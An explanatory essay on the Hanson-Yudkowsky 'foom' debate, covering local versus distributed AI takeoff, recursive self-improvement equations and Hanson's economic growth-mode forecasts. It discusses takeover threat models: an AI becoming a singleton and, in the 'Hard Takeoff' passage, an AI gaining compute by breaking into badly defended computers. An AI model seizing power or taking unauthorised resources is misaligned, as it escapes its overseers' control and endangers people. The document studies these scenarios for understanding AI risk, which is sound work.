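# Robin Hanson's distributed-growth alternative to a local intelligence explosion, from the 2008 foom debate to 2026

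## What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have long disagreed about how advanced artificial intelligence would arrive. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks that a single AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson, an economist, expects an economy of many competing minds that trade, copy one another's advances and speed up more or less together. They debated this mainly in November and December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the essays with a selection of the comments.

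Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to his author page at *Reason*. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Its aim was what he called "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably keeps good values however capable it becomes. The urgency of that aim depends a good deal on whether he is right about how AI will arrive.

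### Common ground and the odds

On 18 November 2008, six days into the autumn exchange, Hanson listed seven points of agreement in an essay called "Setting the Stage". Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and worth thinking about already. It would more likely than not come within a century, even if progress to date did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Programmers might get there by hand-coding, that is, by writing an intelligent program directly from a few big insights and many small ones. Or they might get there by emulation: a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Both men thought long-term historical trends suggestive but weak as evidence, and both thought mathematics and deep insight could beat crude analogy. Both wanted somebody to be working on friendly machine intelligence.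 (The seventh point was that many people say silly things on the subject, and that it is better to ignore them than to believe the opposite.)

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed modestly over whether brain emulation or hand-coded AI would succeed first. Hanson expected emulation, because trend projections put it roughly two to six decades away, while most veteran AI researchers thought success by hand-coding was many decades away. Yudkowsky thought hand-coding was more likely to succeed first.

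Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about how likely it was that a single hand-coded system would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance at less than 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%.

Both figures come from Hanson, and since one is a ceiling and the other a floor, the real gap could be far wider than tenfold. Yudkowsky did not address the number in his printed comment under the essay. He only disclaimed credit for the idea, which he traced to the mathematician I. J. Good. Two weeks later he wrote that a fast, local jump in capability was "likely". Haggstrom (2013), reviewing the e-book, understood him to mean that it was reasonably likely if civilisation does not collapse first. Although Hanson's own number was small, he said in a live debate in 2011 that somebody ought to be working on the chance that Yudkowsky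 was right, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate for the job. He worried that such a dramatic scenario drew attention away from more likely ones.

Their disagreement about the odds reflected a disagreement about method. Hanson relied on concepts from research on economic growth, which many scholars had already tested on many cases, and he complained that Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which no wider community had tested. Yudkowsky answered that a trend is reliable only as long as whatever produces it stays the same. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced the steady improvement in computer chips, so he argued that the trend is weak evidence about a world in which the engineers think a million times faster.

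### The terms of the argument

"Foom" is slang for the disputed event, in which one AI system, by improving itself, suddenly goes from having little power to having more than the rest of the world combined. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later retrospective on the debate, uses nearly the same definition, with "rapid" and "localized" as separate conditions. "Takeoff" is a broader term for the whole period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to dominating the economy, at whatever pace. A takeoff is local if it is confined to one project and distributed if much of the world economy speeds up together.

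Recursive self-improvement means that an AI improves the process that makes AI better, so that each gain helps produce the next. Yudkowsky gave the example of asking an AI to design a better way of storing and retrieving memories than method X. This is an ordinary programming problem, like writing a chess program, except that the AI's own memory runs on method X. The AI can therefore install the answer in itself and take on the next problem with a better memory. He insisted that this differs from how humanity has improved its own situation. Farming fed more inventors and science gave them better habits, but neither changed the design of the human brain.

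Hanson first called emulations "bots". When that name proved unpopular, he suggested "ems", which Yudkowsky accepted, though he wondered what had been wrong with "uploads". Ems matter to the argument because their makers can copy a working mind without needing a theory of intelligence, and the copy starts with a human's knowledge and skills.

Doubling time is how long an economy or a capability takes to double. Hanson estimates that the world economy doubles about every fifteen years, which is a little under 5% growth a year. If it doubled every month, it would grow about four thousandfold in a year.

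Hanson thought Yudkowsky's scenario required implausibly fast growth. He estimated that an AI that starts out unimportant must grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or sixty-odd doublings, to become strong enough to take over the world, and he understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would happen in roughly a week. The world economy, at its present pace, would take about a thousand years to grow that much. Yudkowsky rejected this summary. He pictured people taking some number of years to push an AI up to a critical point, after which it would grow by two to six orders of magnitude before acquiring molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing with machines built at the scale of molecules), and then grow further. He agreed that twenty orders of magnitude in a week sounded wrong, except perhaps at the very end.

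A singleton, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a single decision-maker with no effective rival in the world. Yudkowsky's examples included a superintelligence that shares its nanotechnology with nobody and a federated world government with its own military. A local takeoff would give somebody, or something, the option of becoming a singleton. Their values would determine whether they took that option and what they did next.

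### Speed, locality and outcome

Arguments about foom easily conflate how fast the change is, how local it is, and whether its result is good for people. Yudkowsky noticed that most of his critics disputed that the change would be fast, whereas Hanson disputed that it would be local. Hanson himself expected very fast change. He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a jump in the next century to worldwide growth a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. In his essay "Wrapping Up", of 7 December 2008, he called locality "the real sticking point".

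An audience question at the 2011 debate led to the clearest example of a takeoff that is fast but still distributed. The audience member asked why running a standard brain twenty times faster wouldn't lead to a local foom. Hanson replied that it depends on whether any one team can do it more cheaply than the others. Suppose ten firms each run a tenth of the world's emulated brains, or ems, and all ten learn in the same year to run them at twenty times human speed. An emulated engineer now does twenty years of work in one calendar year. New products arrive sooner and the whole economy grows faster, but each firm still has its tenth. The example depends on the assumption that no firm gets far ahead on cost, and Yudkowsky pressed Hanson on that assumption.

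In response to another questioner, though, both men agreed that a local takeoff becomes more likely if one system takes less time to climb from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability, with every other speed held constant. Hanson's condition about the other speeds matters because a project's lead depends on how much its rivals grow during the climb. If the economy doubles every fifteen years, a project that makes the climb in a year is fast, since its rivals grow by only about 5% in that time. But Hanson said that "a year is a long time" in an economy that doubles every month.

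Yudkowsky said his core argument did not require a local takeoff to happen within a week, and that one lasting two years would carry the same weight. Hanson objected that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is "hardly unheard-of". By then they were arguing mostly about secrecy rather than the growth rate.

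Neither the speed nor the locality of a takeoff determines whether the result is good for people. Yudkowsky feared a local takeoff because he expected careless builders to produce an AI indifferent to human beings. But he did not want a world of many rival superintelligences either. He called a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent", because powerful agents would waste resources seizing and defending territory, and nobody could stop the cruellest from doing as they liked with the minds they owned. In 2011 he said he would prefer more secrecy among AI developers, because a concentrated lead made him feel slightly better about the outcome. Hanson granted that people might well want a singleton if they could choose the kind. But he was alarmed by the conflict that an attempt to create one could set off, because he thought most people who believed such a plan might succeed would see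 it as an act of war, however kind the planned ruler.

A distributed takeoff would not guarantee human safety. Yudkowsky thought this was the weak point in Hanson's position. In his view, it is much easier to argue that AIs will not outrun one another than that AIs as a group will not outrun people. Hanson replied that AIs would depend on law and property to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those institutions by turning on humans. This is a claim about politics, and it could be false even if Hanson is right about growth.

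How people should prepare also depends on which kind of takeoff they expect. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a later round of the same argument, points out that one attraction of a sudden takeoff is that whoever holds the first such AI could do everything right without having to lobby a government. The slower the takeoff, the more useful it is to build up the capacity to steer government and corporate policy, and the less important it is to get every technical detail right beforehand.

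### The debate from 2008 onwards

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued on the blog in June 2008, when Hanson posted a growth forecast based on past economic transitions and Yudkowsky explained why he would not extend that kind of graph past the arrival of self-improving AI. The main exchange ran from 12 November to mid-December, with guest essays by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and ended without agreement. Both men found this awkward because they knew Aumann's agreement theorem, under which two ideally rational people cannot keep disagreeing once each knows the other's opinion. Yudkowsky later told an audience that their failure to agree was "really quite embarrassing".

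That audience was at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, on 29 June 2011. The motion was that the first movers in machine intelligence would quickly come to control a larger share of the world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did. (Hanson (2011), in *Debating Yudkowsky*, gave the wording as a "much larger" share.) Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against. The motion was only about locality, so someone who expected explosive growth everywhere at once should have voted no. The bar was the share that first movers had gained in the earlier revolutions. By Hanson's account, the first industrial regions gained a good deal without taking over the world, and when farming spread, about half of the change came from locals who copied the farmers and intermarried with them.

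Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Support fell from 45 people before the speeches to 32 afterwards, and opposition fell from 40 to 33, so the clearest effect was to make people less sure. Hanson claimed a "win", in quotation marks, and said it probably revealed little about him because contrarians usually win such debates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the 730-page e-book for free in 2013. It contains the essays, the Jane Street transcript, a summary by Kaj Sotala and a technical report by Yudkowsky. It also includes "Foom Debate, Again", a short essay from February 2013 in which Hanson answered the charge that he treated the industrial and farming revolutions as the one true analogy for AI. He called them a useful but weak guide to how often growth jumps and how unequally people share the gains. He fully granted that AIs able to redesign their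 own minds would be something new. But he wrote that dozens of new factors had come and gone over the last few million years, and overall growth had jumped only three times.

In 2016 Hanson published *The Age of Em*, a book forecasting a society of emulated workers. Three years later, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said he could still be swayed by examples of single large innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, and above all by signs of important architectural differences between human brains and those of other primates.

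From 2022 on, as AI systems improved quickly, Hanson restated his position several times. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply by a critic who sides with Yudkowsky, quotes one of these restatements. Hanson wrote that some time in the next few centuries, the world economy is likely to go through a roughly decade-long transition, after which it may double every few months or faster. He was again forecasting very fast growth across the whole world economy. The host of a later debate with Hanson, recorded in *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*, wanted it to be the authoritative sequel to the 2008 exchange. The host compared Hanson to a pufferfish because every question about one belief brought out a network of other beliefs supporting it.

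## The case that one project could pull away from the world

Yudkowsky's case begins with a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would unquestionably follow.

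Good's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a machine may be a better engineer than any human and still find that each improvement is harder than the last by more than its extra ability can make up for. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated it as an open problem how much a mind gains by using its improvements to improve itself further. He quoted the philosopher David Chalmers's version of the assumption Good needs, that a given increase in a system's intelligence produces an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

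### Why progress can jump

Yudkowsky had tried to answer the question less formally in 2008, in a series of essays that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Two of them, "Cascades, Cycles, Insight" and "Recursion, Magic", give five reasons why progress can be sudden. In a cascade, one development makes another possible, as farming led to trade, then debt records, then writing. A cycle is a very regular cascade, in which the output of a process becomes its input on the next round. An insight is a piece of knowledge, such as calculus, that makes a wide range of problems easier to solve. Recursion is a mind working on its own design. "Magic" is Yudkowsky's joking name for whatever a smarter mind might find that people can't foresee, just as Victorians predicted flying machines but not nanotechnology.

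Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Each fission led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. At 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. The doubling took that long only because a few of the neutrons are released late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to cause 1.0006 more fissions per fission, he noted, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

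He didn't think an AI would behave like uranium, since it has to find a new improvement each time. But he thought one could still ask how many further improvements each one leads to, and how soon.

### What recursion adds to ordinary feedback

Feedback loops already exist. Better science, for example, leads to better instruments, which lead to better science. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky separated five levels to show what this loop leaves out. The lowest level is particular problems, such as building a bridge. The second is knowledge, such as how gravity works, and the third is knowledge about how to find things out, such as scientific method. The fourth is the brain's own algorithms, which people use but can't inspect. The fifth is whatever process designs those algorithms.

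For humans, that process is natural selection, so human feedback runs only through the lower levels. An AI that can reprogram itself connects the bottom level to the top, as in Yudkowsky's example of an AI that redesigns its own memory.

Recursion doesn't guarantee an explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of it stopping early. One was an imaginary program that speeds up other programs and is then run on itself. If it becomes 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more savings, its total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. The other was Eurisko, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It had rules of thumb for tasks such as designing fleets for a war game, and other rules for improving its rules, including themselves. It became champion at the game without having played a human before. Then it ran out of useful changes to make, and Lenat couldn't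 get it to improve further.

Yudkowsky concluded that a recursive process should either flatline or explode. Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, a condition he called the "soft-takeoff keyhole". He expected a young AI to flatline if left to itself, so its programmers would have to keep improving it until its improvements led to enough others to keep the process going.

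"Hard Takeoff" describes how an AI that is improving too slowly to matter might speed up by renting a great many computers or breaking into badly defended ones. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it improve only ten times faster, every later improvement would run on all that hardware. Yudkowsky expected the real explosion once the AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. AI systems now play a growing part in that work.

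### The equation for reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky explained the mathematics with bonds. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the money, the total received rises in a straight line. If the owner buys more bonds with it, the total grows exponentially, because the rate of growth now depends on how much has already built up. The simplest equation of this kind for intelligence is

dI/dt = I^k

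Here I is the system's intelligence, dI/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. (Yudkowsky also used k for a different quantity, the multiplication factor in the uranium pile.) Sandberg (2009) explains in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that economists use the same form for the growth of knowledge.

Suppose I starts at 1. If k is below 1, growth is slower than exponential, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. With k = 1/2, for example, I = (1 + t/2)². If k is 1, then I = e^t, which doubles every 0.69 units of time. If k is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time.

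When k = 2, dividing dI/dt = I² by I² and integrating from I = 1 at t = 0 gives 1 − 1/I = t, so I = 1/(1 − t). Intelligence reaches 2 at t = 0.5, 4 at t = 0.75 and 8 at t = 0.875, and it diverges at t = 1.

| Time | k = 1/2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

Yudkowsky reached the same pattern with an example about computer chips. Suppose human researchers double computing speed every eighteen months, and then the researchers start running on the computers. The next doubling takes eighteen months, then nine, then four and a half, and speed goes to infinity after thirty-six months. He called this a naive extrapolation and trusted only its direction, which was that research should speed up if the researchers do.

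The obvious objection is that chip engineers already use computers, so the loop already exists and has produced only steady exponential progress. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky proposed testing the loop's strength by asking how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had sealed ones from 2018. If neither change made much difference, the existing loop would be weak. He said he didn't know the answer.

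The equation leaves out a great deal, including an upper limit, which any physical system must have. Sandberg treats the infinity as a sign that some other process must take over before that date, and thinks the curve may still fit well until then. The equation also allows the loop to speed up without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some fixed time, intelligence can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the improvements are. Intelligence could still grow faster than exponentially, which might be enough for a foom.

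It is also unclear how to measure I, or why k should stay constant. Some recent models avoid the first problem by tracking how efficiently AI researchers use their computers, instead of how intelligent they are. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the exponent in these models is 1 + λ − β. The value of λ is lower when extra researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and β is higher when new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Efficiency becomes infinite in a finite time if λ is greater than β, but Good's argument gives no reason to think it is.

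Hanson found the growth mathematics unconvincing. In "What Core Argument?" he wrote that dozens of factors usually speed one another up, yet their combined effect still tends to be exponential growth with rare jumps. Anyone who picks two of these factors and ignores diminishing returns can get a curve that runs to infinity. This is also a problem for the keyhole argument, because the world economy is full of feedback and has still grown at a steady exponential rate for long stretches. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had stayed constant during that growth.

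### Evidence from life and from brains

Yudkowsky thought the world had been taken over twice before, first by the original replicator, a molecule that copied itself and so started natural selection, and then by the human brain. He didn't count farming or industry. He argued that a graph of the rate at which complex order appeared on Earth would jump at both points. A mutation that gives a 3% advantage needs about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of working parts in a day.

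The evolution of brains mattered more to Yudkowsky's argument, because it bears on whether intelligence gets steadily harder to improve. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. If each step up in intelligence needed ten times the effort of the one before, *Homo erectus* should have taken ten times as long to become *Homo sapiens* as its ancestors took to become *Homo erectus*. That didn't happen, even though natural selection has no insight and tries only small changes to what already exists. Brains in the human line grew about fivefold in about five million years. Yudkowsky compared this with an AI that spreads onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes.

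He said that the gap between humans and chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold at which general intelligence suddenly becomes far more powerful. Five million years is enough time for many complicated adaptations, so the gap may be the result of a long cascade of them. He also thought most of the difference lay in the brain's algorithms rather than its size, which makes it hard to tell how much extra hardware alone would help.

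The evidence also goes only as far as the human level. Yudkowsky thought it would be odd for the easy gains to run out just there, but the sceptic's argument only requires them to run out somewhere between an ordinary human mind and one that can outdo the rest of the world. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it left the question open.

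### Why the gains would stay in one place

Even if all this is right, the explosion might happen to the whole world at once. The equation has no term for rivals, and the variable I could just as well stand for the combined ability of every AI on Earth.

Suppose instead that two separate projects follow the k = 2 curve, with one 0.01 time units behind the other. At the start the leader is 1% ahead. When it reaches 100, its rival is at 50, and when it reaches 1,000, its rival is at 91. With k = 1 the lead would have stayed at 1% throughout. Explosive growth can turn a trivial head start into an overwhelming lead, as long as the laggard can't copy the leader.

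Hanson doubted that condition. He pointed out that early humans' advances in brain design couldn't pass to chimpanzees, because separate species don't exchange genes, so those advances could spread only as humans spread. But among humans, innovations also spread by imitation, and he asked why one AI's discoveries wouldn't soon reach the others.

Yudkowsky replied in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" that AIs would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will form their own concepts of it, so their thoughts about apples will in effect be in different languages, even if the AIs started with identical code. The problem is far worse if their designs differ. In 2008, the builders of a new AI program could get ready-made data, but they hardly ever bought ready-made "cognitive content" and plugged it in, because it was easier to let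 the program learn everything afresh.

He thought similar barriers would apply to improvements in an AI's own code. An AI could adapt a rival's improvement only if it understood what the improvement was for. An AI that understood that much could already do AI theory, and he thought the takeoff would have begun by then.

He also doubted that the world would fill up with specialist AIs that had to trade with one another. An AI that could do biology research as a human does, he argued, would need most of the abilities of a whole mind, so it could learn other jobs too. He compared a mind with human-like skill in only one field to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

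A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* suggested another route to a local takeoff. AI might improve gradually and publicly until everyone has systems as smart as a chimpanzee. If the step from there to human level is small, one group could take it in secret.

Yudkowsky's analysis also ruled out three outcomes. He didn't expect an AI to improve itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Nor did he expect programmers to be able to push an AI smoothly past the smartest humans without it coming to understand its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion. And he didn't expect a diverse population of specialist AIs to speed up together, which was how he understood Hanson's forecast.

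### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson's complaint that Yudkowsky's concepts were untested came from a general rule. In "Test Near, Apply Far" he wrote that new abstractions are far too easy to invent, and that the distant future is the wrong place to test them. His example was that someone who proposes a new kind of matter to fill the voids in distant space should first look for it nearby. In "What Core Argument?" Hanson asked why anyone should accept the origins of life and of human minds as the right comparisons. He preferred his own series of past jumps in economic growth.

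Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before it appeared. Hanson conceded that some observers might not have had enough evidence to predict them reasonably well. In "Underconstrained Abstractions", Yudkowsky added that testing abstractions against history often can't settle which one is right, because more than one fits the same history.

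Yudkowsky claimed that economists don't study where discoveries come from, but withdrew the claim when Hanson and a reader pointed him to a literature on the subject. He looked at some of it and was unimpressed. One influential model treats new ideas as combinations of old ones, which struck him as an economist trying to solve the whole problem of AI in five seconds.

Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in 2013, when he used an argument from the economist Robert Lucas to support his earlier point about trends and their causes. Economists had observed a stable trade-off between unemployment and inflation while the US central bank was trying to restrain inflation. When the bank stopped trying, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the old relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes behind a trend if those causes are about to change. Yudkowsky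 thought that faster, larger and better-designed minds would likewise change the causes of economic growth.

He also complained that people who rely on historical comparisons each choose a different one. The futurist Ray Kurzweil chose the trend in computer chips, Hanson chose farming and industry, and an online critic chose failed prophecies of a new world.

Hanson's formal model of an economy of emulations counted only the number of minds and left out any gains from improving them. Hanson defended the omission by saying that every model has to leave things out, and that leaving out a factor doesn't mean thinking it negligible. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the omission made Hanson's forecasts too low. He also granted that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data.

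A reader of the original post of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* used the reactor story against Yudkowsky. The reader argued that Fermi could say which layer of uranium would start the reaction because he had a powerful theory, and that in this debate Hanson was the one claiming to have one. Another reader answered that Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no model to quantify his predictions. Yudkowsky's 2013 report didn't supply one either. In it, he asked both sides to write down the returns they assumed on investment in intelligence, so that historical evidence could rule out some of those assumptions.

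## The forecast of a new and faster era of growth

Hanson took his numbers from a model of the world economy, not a model of minds. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides the last two million years into a few long eras, called growth modes. In each, the economy grows at a roughly steady exponential rate until a much faster mode overtakes it. Hanson revised the paper in 2000 and has drawn on it in his arguments about AI ever since.

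### The data and the fitted eras

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two, so Hanson used a series by the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated past output from population figures. This method is reasonable for most of history, because when people live close to subsistence, twice as many people produce roughly twice as much. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer estimates of about 10,000 people in two million BC and half a million in 750,000 BC. The finished series had 54 data points.

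Hanson's simplest model adds up several exponential curves, one for each mode of growth. A fast mode that starts small goes unnoticed for a long time and then dominates the total. Suppose the old economy doubles every 900 years, and a new sector that makes up 1% of output doubles every 15. The whole economy grows at about 0.12% a year, compared with 0.08% without the new sector. A century later, the new sector makes up half of output, and growth is above 2% a year.

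The Industrial Revolution was more gradual than this. To fit it, Hanson needed an extra curve with a 58-year doubling time, and he found it hard to say what that curve stood for. He preferred to combine the modes with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode's output, y is the new mode's output, and a controls how abruptly one gives way to the other. The growth rate of C is an average of the two modes' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is 1, the formula is a plain sum, and a new mode a thousandth the size of the old one gets a weight of 0.1%. Hanson's best fit for industry was a = 0.094, which gives a new mode of that size a weight of about 34%. Industry could therefore speed up the whole economy long before its output exceeded the old mode's. For farming the best fit was 2.4, which means a sharp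 switch. Hanson thought this difference made sense because farmers and hunters competed for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology often proved useful on farms.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings of world product in the era |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
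| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times | more than 9.2 |

The speed-up for foraging is measured against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years before humans appeared. The doubling time for industry is shorter than the fifteen years Hanson usually quotes because, in this model, the industrial transition was only about half complete.

### From past jumps to the next one

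Hanson then assumed that the next jump would be about as large as one of the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by the speed-ups in the table gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The precision of the forecast depends on the choice of model. The plain sum of four curves fits the data almost as well as the preferred model, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but it gives possible doubling times of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years. The longest is about 160 times the shortest figure from the preferred model. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list message from June 1998, Hanson (1998) had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of the final paper, Hanson wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days.

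Hanson gave a simpler version in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum. He wrote that the economy doubled every 250,000 years under foraging and every 900 years under farming, and now doubles every 15 years, so the last two transitions sped up growth about 250-fold and 60-fold. From these figures he forecast a doubling time of a week to a month. His arithmetic is puzzling, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. The same ratios give roughly a week to a month if one starts from the older paper's doubling time of 6.3 years.

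To estimate when the jump might come, Hanson counted doublings. By 2008 the industrial economy had doubled about ten times, against nine for foraging and seven for farming, so a transition already looked overdue. If industry lasts for sixteen doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition would come around 2075. These dates are much less reliable than the growth rates, as Hanson found when he refitted his models using only data up to 1900. The preferred model still put the industrial doubling time at 6.4 years, but it moved the midpoint of the transition from 2020 to 2060. It therefore predicted 22-fold growth over the twentieth century, while the plain-sum model predicted 35-fold and the actual figure was 37-fold.

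Since 2000 the preferred model has instead overestimated growth. Its parameters imply that world product should have grown about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, but it only doubled, according to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020). This doesn't rule out another jump, but it casts doubt on the 6.3-year figure behind the forecast of a doubling time of one or two weeks.

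Hanson's candidate for the cause was machines that could do most mental work. Most innovations improve only a small part of the economy, and he argued that even radical nanotechnology would do little more than lower the cost of manufacturing capital, which made up less than 10% of US output. Human labour is a much larger part, since about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. If machines could do most mental work, firms could make new workers much faster than families can raise and educate them. The cost of these workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and a growing economy would spend more on improving computers. His argument, as printed in IEEE Spectrum, doesn't require the machines to become smarter than people.

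### How fast the change would be

With a three-month doubling time, the economy would grow sixteenfold in a year. At today's growth rate of about 4.7% a year, that takes sixty years. Hanson estimated that if the change began as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from normal fluctuations. It might then grow a millionfold in two more years.

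Hanson has since become vaguer about the date and allowed more time for the change. In 2008 he thought a transition would be substantially overdue if it had not come within a century, and that it would take a few years at most. By 2023 he was allowing a few centuries for it to arrive and about a decade for it to complete. He thought another, even faster mode of growth might plausibly follow within a year or two. He also thought a decade was plenty of time for ordinary testing of large computer systems to reveal that some were not doing what their owners wanted.

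Hanson's growth forecast therefore doesn't support the expectation that AI will change the world slowly. Yudkowsky objected that the forecast might underestimate the speed of growth. He saw no reason why a self-improving AI that thought millions of times faster than people should be limited to a one-month doubling time.

### Why first movers gained less each time

Hanson used the same history to argue that no single project would take over. In *Outside View of Singularity*, a blog post from 20 June 2008, he wrote that early adopters of a new growth mode gain an advantage, but that this advantage seems to have shrunk with each transition. Early humans displaced almost all of their rivals, while the first farmers and the first industrial nations displaced far fewer of theirs.

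One reason is that each doubling of the economy now takes fewer generations. If the pioneers' head start lasts a tenth of a doubling time and a generation is 25 years, early humans had about 900 generations to outbreed their rivals, farmers had fewer than four, and industrialists had a small fraction of one. Hanson admitted that this reason depends on how long a generation lasts, and AI could reverse it. A program that copied itself every hour would go through more than two thousand generations in a three-month doubling.

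Hanson put more trust in the other two reasons. One is that people have become better at sharing information, so an insight can spread without its first holders displacing everyone else. The other is that people now depend on one another over larger areas. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal relative to outsiders. In a November 2008 essay that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson gave most of the credit to information becoming "much leakier", partly because people increasingly shared standards.

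The fitted curves track only the world total, so they cannot show how gains were shared. The claim that gains have become more widely shared is a separate historical judgement about three cases. A reader of *Outside View of Singularity* doubted that it would carry over to AI, because a company can keep an AI's code on its own server, whereas farming and industrial methods are hard to hide from anyone who can see them in use.

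### How far three transitions can carry the forecast

Two ratios, or three if one counts brains, are very little data for estimating the size of the next jump. Yudkowsky asked why these transitions had happened, why they had been similar, and whether the same causes were still at work. He imagined that the next big innovation might be either a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five points to people's IQ. He could believe that the drugs would shorten the economy's doubling time to something like seven years. But he thought a predicted doubling time of one month was far too slow for the AI and far too fast for the drugs.

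Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional. He was giving his expectation before knowing which innovation would come next, not claiming that every innovation would produce the same growth rate. He put the chance that the series would fail to continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it also weakens the forecast as an argument about AI in particular, because an average over all possible innovations is less useful if we already know that the next one is AI.

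*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects more broadly that science advances by finding mechanisms, and that a similarity between past and future eras cannot replace one. Hanson did suggest a loose mechanism. A new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why growth stays steady for so long and then jumps.

Yudkowsky also questioned whether population and output were the right things to measure. A new kind of wolf might be 20% better at hunting but use 10% more energy. It would replace the old kind, though the land might then support fewer wolves. So a better design could leave the population unchanged or even reduce it.

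The data are weak, especially for the foraging era. If the population was 10,000 two million years ago and about 4 million when farming began, it doubled between eight and nine times, or once every 230,000 years on average. Hanson's estimate of the doubling time is little more than this calculation. The period counts as a growth mode in his sense only if growth was steady, and there are too few early figures to show whether it was.

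The various long-run series share sources, so they do not confirm one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces De Long's series to the economist Michael Kremer's population figures and Angus Maddison's estimates of income. For the years back to 10,000 BC, Kremer took his figures from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for the years before 1500.

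In *Does economic history point toward a singularity?* (2020), Garfinkel asked whether growth over the next few centuries would stay steady, rise radically or fall back towards zero. In the discussion under the essay, he called population figures for most of the world "guesstimates" even between 1500 and 1800. He said that even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He thought three exponential phases were the neatest alternative to continuous acceleration, but found it more likely that growth before industry was irregular, with a rough upper limit that rose from one era to the next. He suggested that evolution and changes in climate might explain most of the variation in growth among foragers.

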